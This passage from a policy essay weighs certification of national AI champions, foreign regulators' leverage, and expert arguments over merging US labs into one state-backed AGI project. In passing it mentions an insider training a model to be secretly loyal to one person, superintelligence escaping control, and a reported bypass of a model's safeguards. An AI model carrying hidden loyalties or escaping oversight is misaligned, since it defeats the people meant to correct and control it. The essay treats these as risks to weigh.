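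Trager and colleagues suggest two similar pressures for AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Both rules could be conditions of certification, so a country that broke either one would lose its own certificate. National regulators would still do the inspecting, so governments would not have to let foreign officials into their companies.

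Suppose that meeting the standard would cost a developer $1 billion a year, and that it earns $200 million a year in each of ten foreign markets. If three of them require certification, the developer would lose $600 million a year by staying out, less than compliance would cost, so it would rather stay out. If six require it, the developer would lose $1.2 billion and will press its government to join. Market access is therefore a strong enough incentive only if the scheme starts with enough members, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest.

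State backing weakens this pressure. If the developer's government made up 60% of its lost foreign profit, staying out of all ten markets would cost the developer only $800 million a year, and it would never ask to join. The government would be paying the other $1.2 billion a year, which would give it a reason to reconsider. But as the aircraft subsidies showed, governments that care about prestige or military supply will keep paying for a long time.

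Champions would also make agreement harder. Trager and colleagues confine their proposal to civilian AI, just as ICAO's convention excludes military aircraft. Fighters are fairly easy to tell from airliners, but a developer that trains one model for both its country's army and its customers could claim the military exemption for most of its important work. A government would also be reluctant to let outside auditors see how it supervises a company that holds its secrets.

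National champions could also help. Two governments that each control one developer can make promises on its behalf, and they have fewer companies to monitor. State ownership did not prevent agreement in aviation. Many of the airlines that flew under ICAO's rules for decades belonged to governments, including Air India when the FAA downgraded India's regulator. In 1944, governments agreed on safety standards and left most disputes over routes and fares to later bilateral deals. An AI agreement could likewise cover only safety and leave out subsidies, which might make it easier for rivals to sign.

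Two objections are harder to answer. A certificate for a country covers the quality of its regulator, and a good regulator can still miss a dangerous product. The United States scored well in ICAO's audits, and other countries relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. AI in a supply chain is also much harder to detect than an aeroplane on a runway. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped design a car part, and anyone can download an open model without crossing a border.

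The proposal has lost political ground since 2023. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration stressed industry-led voluntary measures, whereas the first such declaration, issued in Britain in 2023, focused heavily on safety. Singapore has since proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A first group of members could form without the United States, but they would be threatening to exclude the products they most want to buy.

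### What a foreign regulator needs

Until there is an international agreement, the only outside check on a national champion is what another country's regulator can do alone. Europe's aviation agency could examine China's C919 because its pilots could fly the plane, its engineers knew how to judge it, and the manufacturer, Comac, wanted customers who cared about European approval. No government has all three advantages to the same degree with AI.

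| Regulator and models | Access | Technical staff | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, on Chinese models | Full, if the developer publishes the model | Skilled but few | Small, since Chinese developers depend little on American customers |
| AI Office, on American models | A legal right, for models on the EU market | Fewer specialists in testing than the developers have | A large market, but Washington may retaliate |
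| AI Security Institute, on American models | Early, but only by invitation | The best funded of the government testers | No legal power |
| Cyberspace Administration, on American models | Little, since the main American chatbots are not on sale in China | Set up mainly to judge content | None over firms that do not sell there |

Open models are easier to examine than closed ones but harder to withdraw. The American center didn't need DeepSeek's consent to test its models, but it could not have recalled them whatever it had found. To examine a closed model, a regulator needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right to see it, but can then cut off access at once. A government would probably prefer its national champion to keep its best models closed and secret, which would leave foreign testers with the least to examine.

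Chinese and American developers also sell little in each other's markets, so neither country's regulators have much of the leverage that led Comac to submit its aircraft to Europe's test pilots. The regulators best placed to check either side's champion are therefore in third countries, where both want customers. India, Brazil or the Gulf states could require test results before buying, but most of them lack the staff to judge the results and would have to rely on somebody else's tests.

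Britain and the EU could fill part of that gap together. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it could in principle use British testers along with its own market and legal powers. But developers invite the British institute in before release partly because it can't punish them, and they might stop if its findings could lead to an EU fine.

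## Expert arguments for and against a single state-backed AI project

So far, governments have backed and tested developers that still compete with one another at home. Some people want the United States to merge its leading developers into one project that the government backs and largely directs. Such a project would be a national champion with no domestic rival.

### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single state-backed project in June 2024, in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, once officials believed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was close. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers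 would move to a secure site. He imagined something like a joint venture rather than a government purchase of the companies, with the labs in roughly the position of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Merging American labs into a single project would stop them from racing one another. Pooling their chips and scientists would also put the project ahead of China, and it could give up part of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thought that only a government could protect the models from Chinese spies. He also argued that an elected government should control a technology this powerful, not whoever runs a company.

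Others soon made similar proposals. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, drew on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project.

In 2026 several calls for a state takeover came from critics of the companies. Schneier and Nathan Sanders complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to put humanity first and then given in to the market. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, and he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he would never want one. These writers mainly want to take power away from the companies,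 so they would probably dislike a joint venture that left private owners in place.

The US government had not merged any AI companies by December 2026, although it had discussed buying shares and had held back particular models. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong.

### Ending the race at home

Merging labs into one project removes one reason to cut corners on safety, the fear that another American lab will win the race. In most race models, fewer rivals mean less risk unless the prize for winning grows. Aschenbrenner doubted that a law could achieve the same result, because he expected a year in which the situation changed every week and someone had to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months.

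Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They accepted that one project would reduce racing among Western labs, but thought the gain might be modest because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow separate labs. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

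With one project, fewer people would have both the skill and the motive to expose a fault. A merger would also leave an AI regulator with no second American firm for comparison, as the FAA had none for Boeing. The regulator would be examining its own government's project, and American regulators already seem less willing to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones.

Hadshar and Davidson worried more about concentration of power. A lone project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with a competitor, so everyone else might have only much weaker AI. Someone inside could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice. Congress could write safeguards against these risks, but they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that a merger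 would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stressed their uncertainty.

Aschenbrenner thought private control of superintelligence was more dangerous than government control. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, he wrote, whereas courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for generations. But those restraints work partly because a general needs soldiers. Aschenbrenner himself noted that a rogue chief executive would not need the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a rogue official. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude that the AI itself would have to refuse illegal orders, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that. This is one of their three objections to a race.

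The comparison depends on what would happen without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson mostly assumed the alternative was several labs under sensible regulation, and they listed a failure to regulate as one way their guess could be wrong. Congress has since failed to pass even the bills described earlier, which makes their preferred alternative look less likely. But Congress would also have to design the merged project's safeguards.

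### A lead to spend on safety

A hypothetical example illustrates the idea of spending a lead. Suppose the United States is on course to build a dangerously capable system in 24 months and China in 30, and pooling American computing power would shorten the American timeline by six months.

| | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American labs | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
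| Merged project, China does not react | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Merged project, China speeds up | Month 18 | Month 22 | 4 months |

If America uses its whole lead for safety work, it has until China catches up. A merger therefore gives it no more time in total, even if China doesn't react. But it gives America twelve months instead of six to study a powerful system, and Forethought considers that stage the most valuable for safety work. If China speeds up, the deadline comes eight months sooner and the study time falls to four months.

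Hadshar and Davidson thought that China would probably react to a US merger of AI labs, and that Beijing might merge its own labs faster than Washington. They also expected bureaucracy to slow an American project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it awkward to pause, much as Soviet officials did with the Tu-144. But China may not be able to speed up much without better chips.

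A merger might also lose the expertise it was meant to pool. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, points to tacit knowledge, the skills that staff have but never write down. A government that forces a lab into a project can seize the lab's computers, but researchers can resign and take those skills with them.

There is some evidence that a developer in the lead will hold back. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic released its Mythos model in 2026 only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. But that was one company's decision about one model, made when no American state-backed project was under orders to win.

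### How a rival might answer

Katzke and Futerman start from the advocates' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It could race harder, steal the models, or attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. Good security would make theft harder but an attack more tempting.

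They see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war. China might not grasp what is at stake, but then America would have no need to hurry. America might keep the project secret, but its data centres would be too large to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for America to have any lead it could give up.

The threat of war is the weakest part of this argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either nuclear power attacking the other over what looks like harmless research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Theft and faster development are much less risky responses than an attack, so they are more likely.

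Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the other side holds back is p, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above about 11%, so it can make sense even if verification is far from perfect.

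But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a country would need to be at least 50% sure that the other side would hold back before doing so itself, and if it were more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. Aschenbrenner presumably puts the value of an American victory that high, while Katzke and Futerman put it low because the winner might lose control of its system or its democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

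It matters a great deal whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in Beijing's words or actions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, that its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths to it, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they spend far less on it than their American rivals. A secret state programme could exist, but it would need very large data centres.

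If China is not racing, an American project meant to win a race would have less to gain and might start one. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb, and it continued after American investigators had found by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### Keeping the models from spies

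Aschenbrenner thought security alone justified a government project. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has in effect copied the model. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner wanted extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centres, and thought no private company could manage this against a determined state.

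The threat of espionage is a good argument for government help, but a weaker one for merging the labs. The Pentagon already requires competing contractors to protect secret designs, and Washington could do the same for several labs. Neither approach is foolproof. Chinese hackers stole files on the F-35 fighter from American contractors, and Soviet spies got detailed bomb designs out of the Manhattan Project, even though it had one chain of command and the army's protection.

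Forethought adds that one project would give thieves fewer ways to break in but would be a much more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a merger was more likely to stop weaker thieves, such as terrorists and small states, than to stop China. Heavy security could also put off the scientists the project needs, and putting everything in one project would leave it more exposed to a single attack, as Katzke and Futerman point out.

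Some copying does not require a break-in. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on those answers. Guards at a data centre would not prevent this. A merged project could prevent it by not selling its models to the public, but then ordinary people would lose access to the best AI.

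### Who gains from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, questions the motives behind the debate, arguing that talk of an arms race with China brings AI firms government support, makes regulation look unpatriotic, and helps the firms appear too important to fail. Opponents of an American data protection law and of antitrust reforms in 2022 used the race to argue against them.

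Transformer gives more recent examples. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner has also gained. He started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

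Having a motive to make a claim does not make it false, and China's AI industry is clearly a serious competitor. The companies' motives also weaken the case for ordinary state backing more than the case for a merger, because most of them want money and lighter rules while keeping control of their models, and Aschenbrenner's project would take much of that control away. But governments rely on developers for much of what they know about frontier AI, so they need their own evidence about China before they act on a claim that would benefit the person making it.

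### Does a lead make safety talks easier?

Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, but it does not call for a merger. It argues that in a close race, firms would release models faster with less testing, and governments would be afraid to regulate. It argues that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules and make China more willing to talk about safety.

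Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. It competes with Chinese developers, and it recommends tighter controls on chip exports, action against the copying of American models, and more exports of American AI, all of which would help its business. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If that is right, the merger is less necessary, because America could lead with several separate labs.

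Gan's model of agreements gives Anthropic's view some support. In the model, a follower with less computing power needs longer to catch up, so an agreement to pause is easier to police. But the model assumes that both countries already want an agreement, and the dispute is mostly about whether a growing lead would make China want one.

According to the Cairo Review, the more American companies describe AI as a weapon and argue for denying it to China, the more reason Beijing has to treat them as part of a national security project and their safety rules as a way to exclude China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said America's plan for AI dominance had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues argue that a lead helps only if the leader wants to use it for safety, and they see little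 sign that the Trump administration does.

Nuclear history offers mixed evidence on whether rivals can reach agreements while one is far ahead. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The first treaties limiting long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the two countries agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, when the United States was still well ahead.

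### Partial control

Many experts expect or prefer something between private labs and a single project. The Cairo Review describes steps that Washington could take without owning anything. The government could require developers to report on their models and computing clusters, then control who may use the most dangerous models, and then bring some development into classified facilities. Outright nationalisation would come only if those steps failed or a crisis struck.

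The US government has already improvised some control over frontier AI. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the government restricted access to the model. It never became clear who had the authority to decide this. Improvised control can hurt the United States because foreign customers who fear losing access may switch to Chinese models that they can download and keep.

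Forethought suggests two designs. In one, a central project would do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, and competing companies would adapt the models and sell them. In the other, the labs would stay separate, but none could train a much more capable model without a central body's approval. Either could slow the domestic race without putting one organisation in charge of everything, provided the central body could resist pressure from the companies and its own government.

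Governments could also share control. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Hadshar discussed an "Intelsat model" for an international project. Intelsat began in 1964 as a group of countries that jointly owned communications satellites, with the United States as the largest shareholder. Under this model, a US-led coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

### An Airbus for AI

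European proposals start from the fear of depending on American or Chinese models. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that middle-sized powers should build frontier models together. The paper has 29 authors, mostly from European universities and policy institutes, and draws part of its analysis from the Public AI Network's paper "An Airbus for AI".

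The blueprint rejects separate national champions because each country would pay for the same infrastructure and still fall behind. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint projects that the hardware and electricity for one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025.

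Abecassis and colleagues propose a shared developer with a few main sites, to which members would contribute money, computing power or staff. It would not need to satisfy shareholders quickly, so it could put more effort into reliability. They hope that this would attract researchers who distrust the big companies, and that rivals would have to become more responsible to keep their staff.

They mention Airbus only briefly, alongside projects such as the physics laboratory CERN. Airbus's history supports the claim that several governments can keep a joint company going for decades and catch up with an American leader. Airbus also chose a gap in the market, a wide-body plane with two engines, which resembles the blueprint's advice to concentrate on trustworthy AI instead of matching American spending.

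But Airbus took decades to catch up. It began in 1970, struggled for years to sell its first plane, and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A frontier AI developer could hardly stay competitive after such a slow start.

The consortium was also awkward to run. Until 2001 each partner owned a share of Airbus and also sold it parts, so partners could gain by charging more, and they kept their costs from one another. Even after Airbus became one company, German and French teams worked on the A380 with incompatible versions of the same design software. The wiring did not fit, and the plane was about two years late. Because shared projects can be slow, the blueprint calls for appointed managers who can make quick decisions, a structure that took Airbus three decades to get.

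Airbus's good safety record is weak evidence about how multinational ownership affects safety, because every Airbus plane had to earn a type certificate and Boeing's planes became much safer over the same period. An AI developer owned by several governments would need a similar outside check. Otherwise its owners would also be its regulators, though several governments would find it harder than one to hide a problem.

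The Airbus comparison is least helpful on racing. Airbus gave Boeing a new competitor, and in most race models another competitor raises the risk. A very cautious newcomer can lower the risk, but the blueprint calls for a developer at or near the frontier, which would be hard to reach while moving much more slowly than everyone else.

### Facts and values

Some of these disputes concern facts that governments could check fairly soon.

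| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Is China racing to superintelligence? | Whether Beijing pools its labs' computing power or builds much larger data centres |
| Can several labs keep their models safe from spies? | Tests in which government hackers try to steal them |
| Does a country in the lead spend it on safety? | Whether Washington accepts longer delays when its lead grows |
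| Could a project with several owners move fast enough? | How quickly a smaller shared project trains a competitive model |

China's reaction to a merger is harder to predict because it can't be tested repeatedly. Its responses to smaller American steps, such as chip controls and classified testing, offer some guidance. The difficulty of controlling a superintelligent system is also an empirical question, but the answer may come too late to inform the decision about a merger.

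Better evidence would not end the argument, because people also disagree about which disaster is worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China builds one, which would either escape control or leave America at China's mercy. Leaders who think these outcomes are equally bad will build it. A treaty that cut China's chance below 10% would change their minds, so the disagreement is partly about facts.

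Suppose, though, that the 20% consists of a 5% chance of losing control and a 15% chance of Chinese domination. Building then carries a 10% risk of extinction, while holding back carries a 5% risk of extinction and a 15% risk of domination. Holding back is better for anyone who thinks extinction is more than three times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton took that side when he discussed the fear that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

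People also weigh domestic tyranny differently. Forethought asks whether we should prefer a world where America is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Two people who agree on every probability could still answer differently, depending on how much they value their own country's independence, their own freedom within it, and the lives of people elsewhere.
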